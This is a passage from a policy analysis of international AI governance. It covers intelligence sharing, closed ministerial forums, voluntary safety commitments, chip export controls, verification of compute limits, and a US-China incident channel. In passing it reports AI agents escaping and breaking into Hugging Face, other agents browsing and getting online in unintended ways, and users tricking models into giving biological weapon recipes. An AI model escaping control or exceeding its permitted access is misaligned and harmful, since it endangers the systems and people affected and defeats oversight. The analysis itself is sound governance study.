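The nuclear case is the closest parallel to sharing intelligence about AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. If a government has a satellite photograph of a suspicious building, it can show the picture to a few of the agency's staff, who then ask to visit the site. If the inspectors find something, the agency can report their evidence to its members without revealing the original tip.

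*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tested the argument on the IAEA. It found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell, according to a summary of the article.

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the IAEA, and it can keep a secret from some of its members by never showing it to them. In the leak calculation, an organisation with more than 170 members might therefore have only a dozen recipients. This weakens the claim that only small allied groups can keep secrets. A government needs a small number of trustworthy people, and a broad organisation can employ them.

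The effect of secrecy is hard to isolate, though. The agency got better at protecting intelligence in the years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, but it also gained new inspection powers that decade. States that supply intelligence also gain influence over what the agency investigates, and can hold back whatever doesn't suit them. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, warned that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the intelligence services and the organisation receiving it, but still considered it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

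An AI organisation would also need governments to report on their own companies after an accident like the one in July, whereas in the IAEA example a government informs on another state. A confidentiality system could protect the company's trade secrets, but a government might still stay silent to avoid embarrassment or new restrictions on its industry. The UN's scientific panel on AI couldn't currently do this job because it can't demand test results.

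### Who can check what ministers claim?

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. In August, Australia's minister gave figures for the speed of cyberattacks without citing a source. If they came from a private briefing, independent scientists can't check them, and other ministers may repeat them without knowing what they measure.

Companies may influence these claims. Developers know far more about their models than ministers do, and they have an interest in which tests governments use and which models they restrict. Three developers sent executives to lunch with the G7 leaders at Evian. Even if everything the executives said was accurate, nobody outside the room could challenge what they left out.

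Private talks can also help whoever controls something that everyone else wants. Agranov and Tergiman's *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* reports a bargaining experiment with different degrees of competition. In the competitive version, participants privately asked those with power for favours and made back-room deals. When the researchers required all messages to be public, participants competed less and ended up with more equal shares. A laboratory game is much simpler than diplomacy, but allies who want access to American models are similarly tempted to ask Washington for private exceptions, and a government that gets one has less reason to fight for a rule that would protect them all.

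Closed talks may also harm the countries left out of them. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines disputes at the World Trade Organization, whose procedures encourage governments to settle through private consultations. It cites evidence that governments are more likely to settle in private, but argues that privacy also lets them make deals that disadvantage other states.

Parliaments could watch for such problems, though originator control can keep information from them too. Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can read secret documents, but the Justice and Security Act 2013 lets ministers withhold information from the committee if it came from a foreign government that doesn't consent to its disclosure.

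Access-to-information laws contain similar exceptions. In Canada, officials must refuse to release information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, unless that government consents or makes it public. Australian law also exempts such information. A request for records of the Sydney meeting would therefore be more likely to produce the agenda than the American minister's remarks.

Legislators have still obtained some useful answers about AI diplomacy, including on the review of the June export ban and on Britain's separate cyber security agreement in Paris. The officials were describing their own governments' actions, so they did not need another state's permission to answer.

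Participants in closed meetings have disclosed less. The Canadian minister's remarks about his September meeting and the British-Canadian statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer don't show which countries attended or how frank the discussion was.

A closed meeting can also hide the fact that nobody agreed on anything, as the Sydney communiqué's vague sentence about scrutinising models may do.

Governments could reduce these drawbacks without revealing secrets immediately. Soon after a meeting, they could publish the agenda, the participants and whether they had reached any decisions, then release the minutes years later. Gardner and Woolley concluded that the Federal Reserve's five-year delay was long enough to protect its deliberations, and the Bank of England chose eight years for its transcripts. With a delay of at least five years, minutes of the Sydney meeting would appear in 2031 at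 the earliest, when most of the models the ministers had in mind will probably be obsolete. That would make the minutes safer to release but much less useful to voters. Under originator control, each government would also still have to agree to publish what it had told the others.

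## Can either kind of forum make its decisions stick?

Neither closed ministerial groups nor broad forums have much power to hold ministers to their promises on frontier AI. Most texts from these groups and forums don't oblige anyone to do anything specific, and individual governments, above all the United States, have the strongest means of enforcement.

### How firmly does a text commit anyone?

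Scholars of international law compare commitments by obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means legal force, and precision means how exactly the text defines the conduct it requires. Delegation means giving an outside body, such as a court, authority to interpret the text and settle disputes.

A binding rule has legal force, and it works best if it is also precise and an outside body can apply it. Soft law means written commitments that don't legally bind the states or companies accepting them. It includes monitored promises, where someone regularly reports on whether the parties keep them, and bare statements, which nobody monitors.

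| Text | Legal force | Main request or promise | Who monitors it publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Country communiqué, 2026 | None | Closer work with companies, exchange of lessons | Nobody |
| G7 digital chair's statement, 2026 | None | Common methods for assessing risk, to be considered | Nobody |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | None | Proposals for risk thresholds | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None | Voluntary projects on access and growth | Nobody |
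| Hiroshima code, 2023 | None | Eleven actions by AI developers | Companies, reporting on themselves |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | None | Published safety frameworks with thresholds | Independent researchers |

The four texts that governments addressed to themselves are statements with no monitoring. The only two texts with any monitoring are requests for companies to act. The Council of Europe adopted a binding treaty on AI in 2024, but its parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

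Governments have good reasons to prefer soft law. They can agree on it faster, it constrains them less, and they can revise it as they learn. The Seoul ministers, for example, left cyberattacks out of their description of severe risks. If that description had been in a treaty, they would have needed an amendment within two years, and each party might have had to ratify the change.

Penalties also hurt the governments that impose them, since cutting off trade means lost sales for exporters at home. Agreements to coordinate, such as one on a common form for incident reports, don't need penalties. But a company that promises to hold back a profitable model has a strong reason to cheat, and so does a government that would benefit from the company's success.

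### Who can punish a broken promise?

Members of a forum can pass laws that fine companies, which the forum itself can't do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two laws that build on the safety frameworks companies promised at Seoul. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

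An obvious weakness of the Californian approach is that a developer can leave itself less to violate by promising less. National law is also little use against another government. If five ministers agree to pass similar laws and one parliament refuses, the other four governments can object but cannot force it to act.

Export controls can reach across borders. A few states control the supply of advanced chips and can withhold them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies, among others, from renting abroad the computing power they can't buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets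 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts serving a restricted company. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't tell them, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The department also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions. It can therefore put pressure on a company and its host government without asking any forum.

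But the controls can't take back chips that China already has, or stop it from making its own. Washington can also give up the controls in trade negotiations. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, it suspended for one year a rule extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). An ally that had relied on the rule could not have kept it in force.

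Access to the best models is another chokepoint, controlled by developers and the governments that regulate them. The June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models showed how quickly a government can use it. Cutting off access hurts customers who depend on a model, so it works better against allies than against a rival with its own developers. It doesn't work for models that anyone can download. The November chip rule also formally removed an earlier licence requirement for exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington would therefore probably act against particular companies again, as it did in June.

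The EU has no comparable control over chips or models, but it has a large market. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer that wants European customers has to take the fines seriously. But a developer can avoid most of the risk by not selling a model in the EU, and rules about selling are poorly suited to accidents inside a laboratory. The research model responsible for most of the July attack on Hugging Face was not on sale anywhere. Smaller countries can also set conditions, as Barbados wants to do when its government buys AI systems, but a company can more easily give up their business.

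In published peer review, governments examine one another's conduct and release the findings. The process doesn't depend on controlling a chokepoint, so small states can take part on equal terms and rivals can belong to the same system. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also publicly lists states that fall short. No AI forum seems to conduct such reviews of its members' handling of frontier AI. Reviewers would need precise promises to compare conduct against, and governments have made hardly any.

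The UN Security Council has the greatest legal power. All UN members must carry out its decisions, and it can impose sanctions on a state. It can also affect companies indirectly by ordering states to regulate them. In resolution 1540, in 2004, it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A similar resolution could order every state to make its AI developers test whether their models help with such weapons. But the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, can each veto a resolution, so the Council couldn't punish either of them. It could act against a country that no permanent member wants to protect, as it has against North Korea.

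### Who reports under the Hiroshima code?

The G7's Hiroshima code contains 11 actions for developers, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on how they manage them. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies were applying the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire in February 2025.

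By 30 November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 for 2025 and 35 for 2026. They came from a little over 40 organisations, many of which reported in both years. These organisations include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea, but not Meta or xAI.

The OECD released a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026, with separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. The French developer Mistral AI was among those without one. Others may follow, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, but the rate is low given that a company can keep the pledge by answering questions about itself.

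Most of the reports also contain little that outsiders can check. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and draws on interviews and a survey. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. The reports are hard to compare because thirteen covered the whole company, one covered mainly particular models, and ten mixed the two.

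The questions were partly to blame, because many asked only whether an organisation did something, not how. Some developers of large models had the staff to answer in detail but instead referred readers to documents they had already published. The OECD doesn't screen or verify the reports before publishing them, so a false answer would stand until someone else noticed it.

The second version hasn't fully solved this problem. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the measures that companies publicly report, describes it as an improvement but notes that a company could still explain its process for managing risk without naming any risk or saying what it does to reduce one. The study proposes that companies report against a fixed list of safeguards and link each safeguard to a risk, so that readers could compare two companies, or the same company in different years. The US standards agency already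 publishes a suitable list, with 72 categories of practice.

The governments behind the code have not always pressed companies to follow it. According to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025), G7 leaders barely discussed the governance of the most advanced AI when they met in Canada in June 2025, two months after most of the first reports arrived. Still, the code and the questionnaire did produce reports that people can criticise, while the Five Country ministers have not asked companies for anything that outsiders could count.

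### Did companies keep their promises from Seoul?

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 accepted more demanding terms. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they couldn't keep the risk below a threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

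By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhipu AI developed the model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

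A framework can satisfy the promise and still be weak. Stelling and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest standard. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

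The researchers deliberately set a high standard, and they accepted that AI companies have had far less time to develop such practices than airlines or nuclear plants. But they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion. Low scores are therefore partly a choice, since for many criteria at least one competitor had already promised something better.

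The companies lost many points for vague wording about the most important decisions. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some had also weakened their promises in later versions without giving a clear reason. These weaknesses make the pledge not to deploy an intolerably risky model hard to break, because a company that never defines "intolerable" can always claim to be below the threshold.

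Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks rather than their behaviour, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share its test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

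A broader assessment in July 2026 had similar results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports grades for safety frameworks from B− to F, with a median of D. No company scored above C+ overall, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The reviewers relied mostly on public material and a survey. Four companies did not complete the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so some low grades may reflect missing information more than carelessness. Two of the four, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had never signed the Seoul commitments.

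Companies also had mixed results on earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. The association's published guidance on carrying out such commitments may have helped its members, but they also include some of the richest developers, which can most easily afford to comply.

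Voluntary promises seem to work best at getting large companies to write things down, which helps when a legislature later wants to make the promises binding. Most of the companies that the EU and California wanted to regulate had already published safety frameworks, so neither had to invent them.

### Pax Silica: a group built on chokepoints

Pax Silica, an American-led coalition of states that supply chips, minerals, money or other things AI companies need, ought to be better placed than the other groups to enforce its decisions. India became its tenth signatory in February 2026, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The same ten signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

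Two of the most important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, were missing. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. Anews reported that a US official expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, but it is unclear whether they did.

The full text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the technologies and infrastructure the signatories want to protect. The definition of sensitive technologies covers goods, software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage, which probably includes model weights. The signatories called protecting these things a "shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups would deal with the security of AI itself. They also reaffirmed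 the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves each government free to set its own policy.

The declaration is not binding. The signatories didn't promise to withhold chips from any country, inspect data centres or supply one another in a crisis. They set no deadlines or penalties and appointed nobody to monitor what they do. Officials at the meeting discussed what the working groups might deliver in six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), so firmer commitments may come later. The signatories also didn't agree on a name for the technology, and some of them use "super intelligence" to refer to artificial intelligence, according to a footnote.

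The Commerce Department released its chip rule the next day. It requires new licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, two of the countries that had just signed. Chip designers headquartered in Israel, also a signatory, can't get the "authorized" status open to those in many allied countries. Holland & Knight expected these designers to face immediate disruption unless they already had separate approval. The rule has exceptions, including for certain recipients in the Emirates that Washington has approved in advance.

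Washington may have had good reasons for the chip rule, since it considers Singapore one of five countries with a high risk of chip diversion, and a promise to protect sensitive technology means little if a member leaks it. But the timing shows that the United States does the enforcing. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the chip rule, and nothing in the declaration required either to consult the other signatories. The United States can use its chokepoint to discipline a member, while Singapore has no agreed way to challenge the decision. The Five Eyes allies likewise had no agreed way to challenge the June ban on Anthropic's models.

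A coalition could bind its strongest member only if that member accepted limits on its own controls, such as a duty to give notice or to allow appeals to a joint panel. The other members would need to offer something in return, perhaps tighter customs checks or access to their minerals.

### Checking a limit on AI development

These powers are of little help if nobody can tell whether a country has broken its promise. Suppose the United States, China and other countries agreed that nobody would train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a developer might achieve 40% in practice. Training a model at the agreed limit in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips, which would draw about 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. With 750 chips, the limit in the American export rule, the same training would take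 more than ten years.

A project on this scale is hard to hide completely, but inspectors would have to do more than find the building. Each country would have to declare its large data centres and the chips inside them, and inspectors would compare the declarations with factory and sales records to detect undeclared chips kept elsewhere. They would then have to establish what the declared chips were doing, because from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need computer logs, and might have to repeat a small part of a training run to check that it produced what the developer claimed. They would also have to look for developers that split one run between several sites.

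The limit on computing would need regular revision. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, after three years a developer could reach that capability with an eighth of the original amount. A limit on what models can do, like the thresholds ministers discussed at Seoul, would avoid this problem, but inspectors would have to test the models themselves, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

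Allies can do all this to one another if they choose. Against a rival, they would have to rely on satellite pictures, purchase records and spies. Suppose a rival has 100 large data centres, two of which are breaking the limit, and analysts detect 90% of violations but also wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent sites. They would expect to flag about seven sites, five of them innocent. Someone would have to go inside to find out which are which, and the rival's government controls access.

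Pressure can sometimes secure access. Data centre operators in Malaysia may answer questions about their customers because they want American chips, but operators in China that use Chinese chips have no such reason. Force can also secure access. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council required it to accept weapons inspectors, but China and the United States could veto any such resolution against themselves.

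The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites because the states concerned have signed agreements allowing it. A closed group could design a similar system for AI and test it on its own members first, but China would have to sign an agreement before the group could inspect anything there. China would almost certainly ask to inspect American data centres in return, and President Trump has already rejected international control of AI.

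## What happens when rivals and other states are left out?

Inspectors could check China's data centres only if China signed an agreement, but the G7 and the Five Country ministers discuss AI without China. They also exclude most countries that aren't rivals. The allies keep China out because they distrust it, while countries such as Ghana are absent mostly because they have never been members. China can still build dangerous models if it is excluded, whereas Ghana is more likely to be hurt by models built elsewhere.

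### Why keep a rival out?

A government that explains how it detects attacks also tells a possible attacker what to avoid. The danger is clearest when governments share unrepaired software flaws. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it, and foreign governments can't stop the ministry from passing the details to state hackers. Allied ministers who gave their Chinese counterparts a list of flaws would have to assume that Chinese intelligence would soon have it too. Even a test result without details can help. A rival that learns an American model found a way into a certain make of industrial control system knows that a way exists and where to look.

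A rival could also use the talks to slow its competitors. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and both governments agree to stop training larger models for six months. If the Chinese developers secretly carry on, the American lead is gone by the end of the pause. President Trump has voiced this kind of worry. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS News in November, but he did not want to put the United States in a "deep second position", according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

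Even a harmless conversation about safety gives a rival leverage, because the other side wants the meeting to go well. China wants looser American restrictions on advanced chips. Trump put off tougher chip limits before flying to Shenzhen to see President Xi in November, according to US media reports cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and he told reporters that it would be unwise to insult China just before arriving. But his administration still released its rule against renting out computing power to Chinese companies three days before the two men met.

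The fear that China would block a text is a less persuasive reason to exclude it. China could do so only under a consensus rule, and at Seoul the other ministers signed without China. Excluding China also would not remove the United States, whose government was the most openly opposed to international rules on AI in 2026.

### What do the allies miss?

Some of the danger arises in China. In October, investigators reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division conceded that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways, but its review found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It traced the activity to tests of other companies' models. AFP also relayed claims by American security companies that the Kimi models of Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had got online when they shouldn't have,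 and that users could trick them into giving recipes for biological weapons. Security companies have a commercial interest in alarming findings, so these claims need independent checks, which are easier to arrange with Chinese cooperation.

Americans also know less about Chinese accidents than about their own. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Chinese laboratories were afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation abroad. The small number of known accidents in China is therefore weak evidence that few have happened. Chan thought Chinese models, though behind the American frontier, were already capable enough to "cause some real trouble".

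Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in November that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead may help American defenders find flaws first, but it doesn't make Chinese models harder to misuse. Only their developers and the Chinese government can tighten the safeguards before release, and both would need to know what went wrong.

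Chinese organisations also use much of the same hardware and software as everyone else. After researchers found serious flaws in its processors in 2017, Intel told some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, before it told the US government. This was alarming from a security point of view, but companies that run huge numbers of Intel processors needed time to prepare repairs. A rule against telling anyone in China about a flaw early would leave many computers exposed, including some that foreign customers rent.

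Exclusion can also increase mistrust. The five ministers may regard a discussion of AI models as purely defensive, but a Chinese planner who reads their communiqué can't tell whether they discussed stopping attacks or launching them. If he prepares for attacks, the allies will see that as a reason to prepare more themselves. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and ignorance makes it worse on both sides. China has complex rules on how people may use AI, and AFP reported that some Chinese companies are deliberately scaling back their models' hacking abilities, yet Trump told CBS News that China had "no guardrails" on AI except for whatever Xi decided.

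The best evidence of retaliation comes from trade. In October 2025 China answered the American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both governments then shelved their measures under a truce. But cutting companies off from chips is much more hostile than holding a meeting without China. China has had decades to get used to the G7 and the Five Eyes, and it agreed to a dialogue with the United States on AI only a month after the five ministers met in Sydney. Leaving China out of a small meeting probably does little harm if its officials can discuss accidents somewhere else.

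### China at the summits

Britain had to weigh these arguments before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. In September 2023 James Cleverly, then the foreign secretary, announced that the government had invited China. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading countries in the technology. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from the same party, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool for state control and national security, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Sunak refused, and defended the invitation in a speech a week before the summit.

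The British government followed both pieces of advice. On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the opening session that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were also listed as participants. On the second day, the leaders of ten states and the EU discussed testing with the companies, and China was not among them.

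Both sides gave up little under this division. The first day's discussions dealt with risks in general, so Chinese officials had little chance to learn anything secret. China's signature gave the declaration more weight than one signed only by allies would have had, but it committed China to nothing specific.

Signing the ministers' statement at Seoul six months later would have been a bigger commitment for China, because it would have faced pressure to apply the planned risk thresholds to its own companies. This may be why China joined the discussions but didn't sign. Another possible reason is that Chinese officials saw the ministers' text as part of an allied project, because the ten states and the EU had signed their leaders' declaration the day before. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did sign the separate company commitments in Seoul, including the promise to set thresholds, so Beijing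 does not seem to have objected to every use of them.

China has signed three of the four main summit texts, all but the one from Seoul. The United States has also signed three, all but the one from Paris, so the record hardly supports the view that China is the country that prevents agreement.

### China's proposal for its own organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi promoted it that autumn in South Korea, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. According to *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*, on the Greek news site Liberal.gr, he said the organisation could set rules for governing AI, strengthen cooperation and make the technology a global public good. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Trump had flown home after meeting Xi, so he was not at the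 leaders' session to oppose the proposal.

It is unclear how far the proposal has got since then. Xi's speech, as the site reported it, stated the organisation's purpose but not its members, voting rule or starting date. These details matter more than the location. If any country can join and vote, the organisation will be another broad forum, hosted by China. If China chooses the members, or pays for most of the work and decides what it covers, other governments will have reason to see it as a Chinese bloc.

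In the autumn of 2026 Chinese officials emphasised forums other than the Shanghai organisation. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing may now give the Shanghai organisation lower priority, or it may be pursuing all three channels at once.

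The timing of China's proposal doesn't fit well with the warning, sometimes drawn from it, that excluded rivals will form groups of their own. By July 2025 Britain, South Korea and France had all invited China to their summits, and China had signed the Paris text five months earlier. American chip restrictions may have encouraged the proposal, but a country with China's ambitions might well have made it anyway. The proposal also appeals to governments that belong to few other groups, because Xi offers them a share in a technology that the allies have mostly warned them about.

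### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Rivals can also hold closed meetings with each other. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

On 20 September, shortly before the Washington visit, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, but the officials also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Five days later the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day. The governments published separate statements rather than a joint one, and ChinaTechNews'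 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table adds what officials told reporters.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both leaders agreed to use | AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
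| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Global rules | Trump opposes them | The dialogue is a pathway to global governance, with the UN at the centre |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House listed the new name, "super intelligence", among the points the leaders had agreed on, but China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name could affect what the channel is used for. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a channel for "super intelligence incidents" might seem to exclude accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Washington now uses the term for all AI and probably intends no such limit, but it would help if the two governments put that in writing.

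The United States and China also want different things from the talks. On the day the Washington talks opened, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Xi spoke that day of keeping AI under human control, and his foreign minister soon called for global rules. An incident channel could still work, because a government can act on an alert whatever it thinks of the UN.

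Bessent wanted the dialogue to address dangers that neither government welcomes. His possible topics included autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, he added methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Describing how a laboratory tests for dangerous abilities reveals less than sharing the results, although a rival could still use a good test to measure its own progress.

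#### What would an alert involve?

The July break-in shows how hard it would be to use the channel in time. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, twelve days after their escape began. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese investigators would have spent that time examining a skilled intrusion by an unknown attacker. If they had traced it to American systems, they might have blamed the US government, which could have corrected them only after OpenAI told it what had happened.

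Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments would also need to agree on which incidents require an alert, and each would be tempted to leave out its own embarrassing accidents. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

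#### What happened in Shenzhen?

Officials were supposed to settle the details around the APEC meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, but there is little sign that they did. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) gives China's account, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reports that the two sides promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The White House had not yet published its account.

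Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. The statements are compatible if he meant rules that each country writes for itself.

Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is wider than the understanding with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, but vaguer. A person who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is involved in some sense, and either military could decide that a given strike is not "major". The sentence on AI that Global Times quoted from the Chinese account refers to human control in general and doesn't mention military operations. According to *Trump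 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thought talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since allegations that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. She told CNA that Chinese officials could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Bessent leads the American side of the economic talks, but he had publicly complained about delays at the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least name the people responsible for the channel.

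Washington and Beijing have so far held private talks and announced the same two arrangements in almost the same words, but they have not shown that an alert would reach anyone. America's allies are outside the channel, so if Beijing warned Washington about a runaway Chinese AI agent in Australian networks, Australia would depend on Washington to pass the warning on.

### States that belong to neither side

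Many more countries are neither rivals of the allies nor members of their groups. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the texts from Bletchley and Seoul. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none.

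The 2024 count of 118 UN members in no initiative is now out of date. It left 75 of the 193 members in at least one, and 87 states have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Even if those 87 include all 75, the other 12 are newcomers, so at most 106 members are still outside. If being eligible to take part counts as inclusion, no member is outside, because the UN's Global Dialogue is open to all of them.

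Members of the newer forums commit to less and learn less about security. The Bletchley declaration contained the strongest warning, and 29 states have signed it, counting New Zealand. The EU's signature covers 21 more. The other 143 countries, including all but three in Africa, are not covered. Signatories received no secret information by signing, but they were present when governments first compared their fears about these models.

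#### What do they lose?

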